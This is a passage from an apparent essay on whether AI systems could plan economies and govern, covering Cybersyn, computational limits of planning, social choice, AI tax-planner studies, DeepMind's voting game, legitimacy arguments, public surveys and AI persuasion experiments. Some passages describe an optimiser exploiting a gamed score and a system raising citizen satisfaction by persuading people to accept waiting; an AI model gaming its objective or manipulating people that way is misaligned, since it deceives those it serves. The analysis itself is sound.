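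Chile tried a modest version of the loop in the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised much of the country's industry and needed a way to monitor the factories. It hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer, whose Project Cybersyn linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Managers reported figures such as output and absenteeism, and software on a mainframe computer flagged unusual changes. Beer wanted factories to keep as much freedom as possible, so a warning went to the factory first and moved up a level only if the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time.

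Cybersyn was most famously used in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used its telex network to learn which roads were open and to direct the trucks they still had, which required fast messages but no optimiser. A simulator of the whole economy was still experimental when the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn automated parts of collecting and measuring but left scoring and choosing to people, so it is weak evidence either way on whether a centre can optimise.

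### How long would the calculation take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave Hayek's opponents their complete table for the sake of argument, and asked how long a computer would need to work out the plan. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) he uses the best guarantee for the fastest known methods, under which the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

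Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. In the town's plan, n and m are both 2. When m grows in step with n, the total work grows like n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little work, since the total depends on ε only through a logarithm. Raising the tolerated error from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the work by just two-thirds.

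The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove, whose count Shalizi uses. In 2012, good software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounds down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for every product in every place. A thousand places would mean 12 billion variables. Because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, the one second would become 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

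Shalizi's multiplication is right, but he combines a theoretical upper limit for the hardest problems with the few minutes that software took on real ones. Taken literally, the formula gives (12 million)^3.5, or about 6 × 10²⁴ steps, ignoring constant factors. A desktop doing 10¹¹ steps a second would need almost two million years for that, yet Shalizi himself reports that it finished such jobs in minutes.

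Real planning problems are easier because most products need few inputs. A bakery uses flour and electricity but no ball bearings. Almost every entry in the planner's table of inputs is therefore zero, and good software skips the zeros. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell used this point in the 1990s to argue that a national plan was computable.

The fastest public supercomputers now do around 10¹⁸ steps a second, some ten million times as many as the desktop. Even the literal formula would then take only 69 days for 12 million variables. For 12 billion, everything depends on the assumptions:

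| Assumptions | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
| Shalizi's: one second for 12 million on a desktop, growth of n^3.5 | 1,000 years |
| The same, on a machine ten million times faster | 53 minutes |
| One second for 12 million on a desktop, growth of only n² | 12 days |
| The formula as a literal count of steps, on the faster machine | 6 billion years |

The estimate of 53 minutes is too optimistic, since no solver keeps a supercomputer fully busy and the real starting time was minutes, not one second. The estimate of six billion years doesn't account for the zeros. Nobody knows the true growth rate for a national plan, because nobody has collected the data for one. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years can therefore no longer be taken as proof that the calculation is infeasible, but nothing here proves that a planner could do it either.

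Faster computers help less when there are fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a full set of engines however few people are on board. The planner can't run half a flight, so each flight is a yes-or-no choice that doubles the number of combinations. A hundred such choices give about 10³⁰ combinations, and the supercomputer would need 40,000 years to check them at one per step. Airline scheduling software avoids nearly all of this checking, but no general method guarantees finding the best plan in reasonable time.

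Shalizi considers splitting the economy into many small problems that separate computers solve on their own. This would be fast, but each solution would take no account of the others. He points out that if the computers traded to reduce the mismatches, the result would look much like firms in a market. He also argues that computing only the optimal prices, as some Soviet reformers hoped to do, would be no easier than computing the plan.

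His other objections, which don't concern speed, are that the planner needs complete data, people lie to planners, and somebody has to choose the objective function. Preparing the data alone can take most of the effort. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about books on Soviet planning, one researcher complains that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

### Choosing the goal

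A firm can aim for profit, but a government that plans the whole economy sets the prices itself, so it can't use them to define its goal. It has to give every product in every place a weight, deciding, for example, how many towels are worth a nappy. An official who set one weight per second, day and night, would need 380 years to set 12 billion.

Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan and leave the details to the planners, but Shalizi objects that filling in the details also involves value judgements. A dictator would have the same problem, since he too has no real preference between most pairs of goods. An AI system could guess from people's behaviour how much weight to give each good, and the guesses might be good, but whoever trained the system would have chosen how it guesses.

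Nor is there a neutral way to combine what different people want. Take three equal groups of voters who rank plans for growth, health and order:

- the first prefers growth to health and health to order;
- the second prefers health to order and order to growth;
- the third prefers order to growth and growth to health.

Two out of three groups prefer growth to health, two prefer health to order, and two prefer order to growth, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever chooses which two plans are voted on first can make any of the three win. An official who wants the order plan to win can put growth against health first. Growth wins that vote and then loses to order.

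In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group; the group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what people think of a third; and no single person always gets their way. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note a related result, that voting systems based on rankings can prevent strategic voting only by accepting another defect, such as a dictator or a restricted set of options.

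An optimiser can avoid Arrow's theorem by measuring how strongly people feel as well as how they rank options, but it then needs an exchange rate between one person's pain and another's, which data can't supply. Parliaments face the same difficulty, so the theorem doesn't favour them over computers. It counts only against an AI owner who claims that the highest-scoring policy is simply the correct one. Markets don't avoid the difficulty either because, as Shalizi observes, people's needs count in a market only up to the money they have. Ferris and Wright's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* defends optimisation as a tool but accepts that it often goes wrong because people struggle to specify what they want to optimise.

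### People respond to the plan

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In its common form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) gives the example of a Soviet manager who did better making ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones, because his superiors counted products. The review treats misallocated supplies as the bigger problem, however.

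An optimiser can make such gaming worse. Suppose the home-visit teams in the town discover that they can rush a round in one nurse-day instead of two. A rushed round still earns 5 points in the formula but does only a fifth of the good. The best plan on paper is now 80 rushed rounds and no clinics, which scores 400, but the real value falls from 260 to 80. The optimiser closes every clinic because it moves resources towards whatever looks most productive, and the false score makes that the rushed rounds.

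One remedy is to write rules that give people a reason to be honest, which economists call mechanism design. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If two people value a painting at £10 and £7, neither gains by bidding anything else. Bidding higher risks paying more than the painting is worth to them, and bidding lower risks losing a bargain without reducing the price. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, such an auction gives rational people a reason to report their preferences accurately, but only under strong assumptions. Better AI doesn't remove the limits of such rules. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), writing a reward function for a learning machine is mechanism design with a single participant, so the known limits of mechanism design apply to reward functions too.

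Rules of this kind work only if people trust the rule-maker to keep them. A factory manager who truthfully reports spare capacity may be given a higher target next year. A government that courts can bind could credibly promise not to use the report against her. Under centralised governance, no other body can hold the ruler to such a promise, so the manager has good reason to keep quiet.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument about dictators in "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Autocrats already struggle to learn what is going on, since officials hide bad news and citizens censor themselves. A machine-learning system trained on this distorted information can confirm the ruler's illusions and make them seem objective. He acts on them, people adapt to his actions, and the next round of data is worse. In the six-step loop, the error enters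 at step 1 and goes undetected at step 6.

### Could AGI collect the missing knowledge?

A defender of planning could reply that Hayek was thinking of human messengers. Much of what the foreman knows is tacit knowledge, which he can use but couldn't write down. Machine learning doesn't need him to, because it picks up patterns from what people do. With AGI, AI systems could also run the machines, drive the lorries and answer the customers. They would then have the local knowledge themselves and could pass it all on to the centre, with no bonus to give them a reason to withhold or distort it.

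*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) simulates a small part of central optimisation. A planner sets rules for agents whose skills and preferences it can't see, infers these traits from their behaviour, and adjusts the rules. But the agents' traits stay fixed, whereas people learn, change their minds and behave differently when they know someone is watching.

The reply is convincing about production, since an AI system that has run ten thousand bakeries may well have better information about ovens than any baker. It is weaker on what people want, because many preferences don't form until people have to choose. Someone who has never had to choose between a shorter commute and a bigger flat may have no settled preference for a sensor to detect. Shalizi adds that even a plan everyone agreed on would disappoint many people, because they guess wrongly about what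 will please them. They need a continuing way to show their disappointment, which they can do in a market by not buying and, in a democracy, also by voting the planners out.

All of these difficulties are obstacles to making a good plan, and a ruler may not need a good plan. Large companies plan internally with imperfect data and survive, and governments have run wartime economies through rationing boards. An AI owner who wants to stay in power needs a plan that keeps basic services running and supporters content. The calculation debate gives reason to doubt promises that such a government would find the best policy for everybody, but much less reason to think that it would collapse.

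### A planner for simulated taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first AI systems that ran most of the loop at once, built by a team at the software company Salesforce. In a simple computer game, agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximise the benefit it gets from its income, minus the effort of working. A planner learns in the same way to maximise the welfare of the whole society, using only income tax. It sets a rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally among all agents.

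Training the agents and the planner together is unstable because the agents have to keep adapting to changing taxes. The team therefore phased in the costs of work, then taxes, and exposed the agents to random tax rates before letting the planner optimise.

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy with 100 agents and a single round of decisions, the AI planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the house-building world with four agents, it beat the Saez tax by 8% on a measure of total well-being weighted towards low earners, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

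The formula did worse because it treats people's reactions as independent of one another. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder made it buy less wood and stone, which cut the income of the poorest gatherers. The agents also learned to lower their tax by shifting income between years. They could not hide income from the planner, so the experiment leaves out tax evasion.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the choice of goal affected which tax did better. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of American federal income tax on the well-being measure, but the federal tax often did better on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI planner's success likewise depends on the chosen definition of welfare, and on agents being unable to react outside the game's list of actions.

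The team couldn't intuitively explain the planner's tax schedules, which put the highest rates on middle incomes in one setting and looked different in others. The 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist* describes its results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". It also warns that someone could use a later version to deliberately increase inequality and hide the decision behind the results of an AI system. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), simulated the trade-off between deaths and jobs in the Covid-19 pandemic and also declined to endorse its policies for actual use.

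Those agents had no knowledge beyond the game. Newer studies use language models that play people with jobs and opinions. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) drew 100 simulated workers from American census statistics and had another language model set their taxes. They claim in the abstract that this planner achieves higher welfare than Saez solutions, but the Saez-type schedule scored higher in both tests of tax schedules. They put the planner within 10% to 35% of it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the planner, because the search for the Saez schedule started from the planner's own solution. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez tax in a different simulated economy. Because the results conflict and both economies are simulated, neither result is strong evidence of how such a planner would perform in a real treasury.

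Karten and colleagues also let their workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare sometimes rose above its level under a fixed tax because each new planner tried something different, so the elections served as a way to search for better policies.

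A government that tests policies on simulated citizens needs to know how closely they resemble real ones. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, and gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of them, chosen at random. After 13 simulated days, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money, whereas real households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. A finance ministry that relied on these agents would expect about 200 rupees of extra spending per grant, when 1,000 to 2,500 was more likely. The simulation's short length may explain part of the gap, as studies of real households usually cover months. A more serious problem is that replacing one language model with another changed every outcome measured, so the ministry's forecast would depend on which model it used.

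### A rule that players voted for

The AI company DeepMind went beyond simulation and let real people judge the result. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four played an investment game for money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule shared it out. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so keeping it pays better, even though everybody would gain if all contributed.

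The researchers wanted an AI system to find the sharing rule that people would like best. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate the players. A learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under that rule and a rival one, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers used the new data to update the imitations and repeated the process. This is the six-step loop, with a vote as the score in step 3.

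| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Shares according to the fraction of their coins each player gave | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| A rule from an AI trained on perfectly rational players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The winning rule rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their coins they gave, which helped those who started with little, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It also beat human referees, with 62% support among 244 new players. The researchers had trained the referees for about an hour and paid them according to the votes they won. The rule did worst in the most unequal games, where it won 47% against the rule that shared according to the fraction given, a result too close to count as a win or a loss.

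In unequal games, the rule from the rational-player AI paid mostly the three poorer players, who had a majority of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and even the poorer players didn't prefer the rule. Koster and colleagues conclude that data on real human behaviour may be crucial for designing such rules. The failure shows the same weakness in step 2 that the Pokhara agents exposed four years later.

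Later simulations suggest that no single sharing rule suits every setting. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) found that equal shares could weaken the incentive to contribute, while shares proportional to contributions could magnify early advantages and trap those who started with little. Some protective redistribution helped when local resources were scarce.

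Because the players voted, the researchers did not have to decide what fairness means, but they still chose the game, the players' starting coins and majority voting, under which a minority could lose every time. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that danger and suggest adding protections like those in law. They also reject the idea that their results support "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies. Unlike the voters in Private Algocracy, their players had lived under both rules before choosing between them, and the AI could not stop them from voting against its rule.

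## Why might people give up a say in exchange for better results?

The volunteers in DeepMind's investment game could go home afterwards, whichever rule they had voted for. Citizens of the imaginary country of thirty million face a harder choice, because the AI-run administration promises them shorter queues and better hospitals only if they give up the power to change course. Doubts about central planning aside, if this administration reliably delivered better health, safety and income than elected governments had, it is not obvious that people would be wrong to accept.

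### What a voter gives up

A single vote is very unlikely to change who governs. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A mother whose child has waited nine months for an operation might well give up that chance for a shorter wait. Many people already feel they have little to lose. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the research nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing.

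Voters already live with unelected decision-makers. Central banks set interest rates and regulators approve medicines, and most people judge both by how well things turn out. A defender of giving up a say for better results would apply the same standard to the rest of government. The purest version of output legitimacy treats elections as a tool for getting good policy, so a society that keeps them out of habit when a better tool exists gets worse policy. On this view, if the new administration prevented 5,000 deaths a year, anyone who wanted the old parliament back would have to justify the additional deaths to the families affected.

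Danaher criticises government by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), but he also gives some of the best reasons people might accept it. He notes that revenue agencies are often short of staff, while algorithms can search financial records continuously for signs of tax evasion. He also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can be fairer as well as more accurate, because they leave less room for an official's unconscious prejudice. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own prejudices into the code, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the problem.

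In *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism*, König and Wenzelburger (2021) discuss the appeal of algorithmic decisions in the context of widespread dissatisfaction with politicians in established democracies. Dissatisfied voters compare the politicians they have with a promised system that has not yet had any scandals.

Each citizen gives up almost nothing by giving up a single vote, but if all of them do it, nobody can remove the government any more. The loss of that power also limits the comparison with central banks, because a parliament can rewrite a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank.

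### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's own objection is about understanding. He models it on a puzzle from the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If some policies really are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists the conclusion because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand, and the experts may be unable to give any. Danaher puts machines in the experts' place:

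1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces both participation and understanding.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so books may sit beside kettles. The workers know this is done to save space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make public administration depend on algorithms in the same way.

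In his view, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax algorithm uses to pick out likely evaders, though not every detail. Knowing only what the algorithm is for would not be enough. He says this is hard to arrange because companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine-learning systems often can't show why they produced a result, and each new program is built on many older ones.

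The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Few voters could explain their country's tax code or their central bank's forecasting model, so most existing governments would also fail a strict test of public understanding. AI systems can also now explain a decision in plain words and answer follow-up questions, which was barely possible in 2016. That helps only if the explanation gives the real reasons for the decision, which a fluent answer may not do.

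The objection also does not depend on who is in charge. An opaque system fails Danaher's test just as badly under a mayor who faces re-election as under an owner whom nobody can remove. Danaher counts both results and procedures towards legitimacy, so he accepts that large enough benefits might justify some loss of understanding. He even argues that trying to dismantle such systems may be morally worse than finding ways to live with them.

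### A kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may eat well and never be beaten, but he is still a slave and has to watch his master's mood. By this standard, citizens whose excellent clinics depend on the will of an AI's owner are unfree, however well the owner behaves.

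In "Angel on the King's Shoulder", a scenario in a 2023 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, rulers use AI systems as ethical advisers that can refuse illegal or wrong orders. Ordinary people have no say, and the essay calls the arrangement a benevolent dictatorship. Pettit's argument applies here too. The adviser may restrain the king, but the subjects can neither instruct it nor replace it, so their protection depends on how somebody else built it.

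Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of neighbours could always band together to interfere with anyone. An elected majority can also dominate a minority, which is why Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest decisions between elections. His theory also has no measure of how much better health would make up for a loss of freedom. Someone with a treatable cancer might reasonably prefer living under a kind master who provides a good hospital to living in a free republic without one.

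Still, even someone who cares only about results should worry about monitoring people's moods. Patients who believe they could lose their treatment for complaining will not complain, and the owner then hears that everything is fine.

### Elections as an alarm

The economist Amartya Sen defended democracy as a protection against famine, observing in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press informs the government where people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to act. China had neither during the famine of 1958 to 1961, when local officials reported harvests that did not exist and, on the estimate Sen uses, nearly 30 million people died. India was also poor, but it has had no comparable famine since independence.

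Sen himself supplied the best counter-evidence. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher death rate from ordinary hunger and disease, compared with China's, killed as many extra people about every eight years as the Chinese famine had in total. Newspapers report famines and voters punish governments for them, but slow malnutrition is less newsworthy. A system that tracked every child's weight might reduce malnutrition more than a parliament has.

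AI therefore weakens the half of Sen's argument that concerns information. A system that runs the clinics could detect hunger before any reporter did, provided that people had no reason to hide it. The other half concerns motive, which better data doesn't change. An owner who can't lose office may know exactly which district is starving and still put other priorities first.

### When nobody can undo the bargain

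The missing motive matters more the longer a bad ruler stays in power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI-run administration keeps living standards 3 points above the level elected politicians would achieve. Each year there is a 1% chance that the owner turns against the public, and living standards then drop to 30 points below that level.

In one version of the bargain, citizens remove the owner after four bad years, and a new owner starts on the same terms. Under each owner, the public gains 99 × 3 = 297 points over an average of 99 good years, then loses 4 × 30 = 120 points over the four bad ones. That is a net gain of 177 points over 103 years, or about 1.7 points a year.

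In the other version, nobody can remove the owner. The chance that the owner's aims are still good in year t is 0.99^t, so the expected result for that year is

3 × 0.99^t − 30 × (1 − 0.99^t)

| Year | Citizens can remove the owner | Citizens cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| 10 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| 25 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| 50 | +1.7 | −10.0 |

Both versions look the same in the first year. From the tenth year onwards, the irreversible bargain has a negative expected result each year, and by the end of the nineteenth it has lost all its early gains. To break even over 50 years, it would need a yearly gain of 8.4 points instead of 3. Even if the public can remove owners and each bad spell ends after four years, the public still loses when the yearly risk rises above about 2.4%.

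Whether the bargain is worth accepting also depends on age. If it is irreversible, a seventy-year-old who counts only the next fifteen years can expect to gain 7 points, while a newborn who lives to eighty can expect to lose almost 600. Most of the risk therefore falls on people who are too young to vote on the offer.

A defender could object that elected governments also start disastrous wars, and that if their yearly risk is high enough, an owner with a 1% risk might be safer. An owner who never faces an election might also plan further ahead and achieve a larger gain. But Sen's argument implies that the risk would rise above 1% once the owner had nothing to fear. The four-year limit also holds only if citizens can replace the system. In the imaginary country, a new party wins the election and inherits the old contract, so voters have the second version of the bargain but believe they have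 the first.

Outside politics, people seem to understand the value of being able to take back control they have handed over. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* concludes from survey answers about personal AI agents that people may accept the technology "under recoverable conditions", where human judgment and some means of redress remain.

### What people tell pollsters

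Survey results on AI in government vary widely with the question asked. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, a figure of 51% made headlines.

The question had changed, so support had not necessarily doubled. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked people how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". This wording assumes that the algorithm would serve respondents' interests, does not specify who would own it, and leaves most of parliament in place. The published results list four answers, from strongly in favour to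 strongly against, and no "don't know". The university's press release was nevertheless titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

The European average also covers large differences between countries. In Spain 66% were in favour, while 69% of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against. The survey covered 2,769 adults in 11 countries, or about 250 per country, so sampling error alone could put each national figure off by about six points.

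Two other answers from the same survey help to explain the 51%. Only about a third of Europeans wanted AI instead of a civil servant to decide on their own welfare payments. When asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans put ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last. They apparently wanted fewer politicians they didn't trust, which is different from wanting a ruler who governs with AI.

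In the 2025 rounds of the Global Dialogues, which had about 1,000 participants each, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* adds that 28% would let an AI system override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

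In the ninth round, about 37% of people again agreed that AI could decide better than elected representatives. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so, while 49.7% wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

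That last question described something close to this trade, and most people refused it. Many of them agreed that humans should decide because humans, unlike the AI, have to live with the consequences. This reason has nothing to do with accuracy and expresses input legitimacy in everyday language. However, the sample was far from representative, because participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and two-thirds were under 35. The gain was also hypothetical, and people might find a real one, such as a shorter hospital queue, harder to refuse.

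People who trust a chatbot don't necessarily trust the company that owns it. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted the chatbots. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the same gap in three separate rounds. This is odd, since the company decides how the chatbot behaves, and it means that a company might win more acceptance by communicating through its chatbot than directly.

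### One budget, three decision-makers

In April 2019, German researchers tested what people think of AI decisions without asking them directly. They gave 572 volunteers a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget, with a chart of the result. Everyone saw the same budget, but one group read that politicians had made the decision, another that an AI system had made it alone, and a third that politicians had chosen from the system's suggestions. Participants then rated the decision on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how the other two groups' ratings differed from those of the politicians-only group.

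| | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | no clear difference | −0.35 |
| The decision would achieve its goals | no clear difference | −0.22 |
| I accept and agree with the decision | no clear difference | −0.35 |

The researchers had expected people to rate AI below politicians on participation but above them on results, but people rated it lower on both. They liked an identical budget less when they believed that a machine alone had drawn it up, so the good results on which output legitimacy depends may look worse to the public than they do in the statistics. Politicians also scored only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens take part.

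The participants were unpaid German volunteers with above-average education, and the text promised them "optimal results" without showing any. The experiment therefore leaves open whether years of visibly better services would win people over. Participants saw politicians who chose among AI suggestions as no less fair than politicians on their own. The cabinet in the imaginary country begins with this mixed arrangement, but it can turn into the one people reject if ministers stop disagreeing with the suggestions.

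### Approval and consent

In early 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users online and asked how far they approved of the country's social credit systems, both commercial and governmental. Some 80% approved and only 1% disapproved. Support was higher among richer, better-educated and urban people, who might have been expected to worry most about privacy. Kostka argues that many people saw the systems as a remedy for fraud and broken promises, which the courts had failed to prevent. This is much as people who defend giving up a say for better results would predict.

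But approval of this kind falls short of consent. To consent, a person must know what she is agreeing to and be able to refuse without punishment. If the arrangement continues, she must also be able to withdraw later. Most of Kostka's respondents knew the commercial schemes, which gave them perks such as rentals without a deposit. When Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao later told some Chinese students that the authorities could use social credit for repression, support fell. Telling students that social credit helped to keep order didn't raise support, perhaps because they had already heard that.

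Fear also distorts the figures, and researchers can estimate by how much with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only *how many* they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed a view. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues (2024) used this method in China. More than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The study did not ask about social credit, so this gap cannot be used to correct Kostka's figure. But an AI owner who watches the whole population would have the same difficulty finding out what people think, and probably more.

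Even when people sincerely approve of the system and are well informed about it, they can consent only for themselves and only at that time. A majority that is happy with the system in its fifth year cannot consent for the people who live under it decades later.

### Talking people into it

An owner who needs approval can also try to win it through persuasion. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which.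 A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
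| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and study what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

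The AI won mainly because it produced more text. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

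When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation would not keep a population loyal, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. That question matters more here, because citizens who deal with the same system about their taxes, benefits and health would talk to it regularly.

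The experiments probably overstate how persuasive AI would be in politics. Participants were paid and attentive, whereas voters can leave the conversation. Each conversation also presented only one side, without the opponents who would reply in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could even help small charities and protest groups against richer rivals. But they also warn that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions those models will argue for, and equal access for users does nothing to prevent that. In the imaginary country, a party that wanted to cancel the government's AI contract would have to rent its campaigning AI from one of the two companies that own such systems.

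Persuasion also creates a problem for the system's objective function. Suppose the cabinet tries to be responsive by adding a weight for how satisfied citizens say they are. The system can raise that score by shortening the wait for operations or by persuading patients to be more content with waiting. Building hospitals takes years and costs a great deal, while a conversation costs a few pence and can be repeated whenever its effect wears off.

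## Why might rulers stop depending on citizens?

Rulers who try to keep people content, whether by building hospitals or by using a chatbot to persuade them, usually need something from them. A modern state needs people to pay taxes, work, serve in the army and staff government offices. People who can refuse to do these things have bargaining power. In the composite country, they have lost it by the fifth step, when a strike no longer stops anything. Several writers think AI could remove this power in real countries without anyone planning it.

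### What citizens can withhold

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers needed money and men for their wars, so they had to make concessions to the people who supplied them. Representative institutions grew partly out of those bargains. Observatory's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* likewise calls democracy and autocracy "alternative revenue strategies with political consequences".

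Workers haven't always had much to bargain with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how this changed, and could change again, with three equations for a country's output, Y:

- before industry: Y = A × F(T, L)
- since the Industrial Revolution: Y = A × F(K, L)
- with AGI: Y = A × F(K, L + M)

A stands for the level of technology, T for land, L for human labour, K for capital such as factories, and M for AI systems and robots that do human work. F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and the population grew until wages covered little more than survival needs. Industrialisation made labour the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose as output grew roughly twentyfold.

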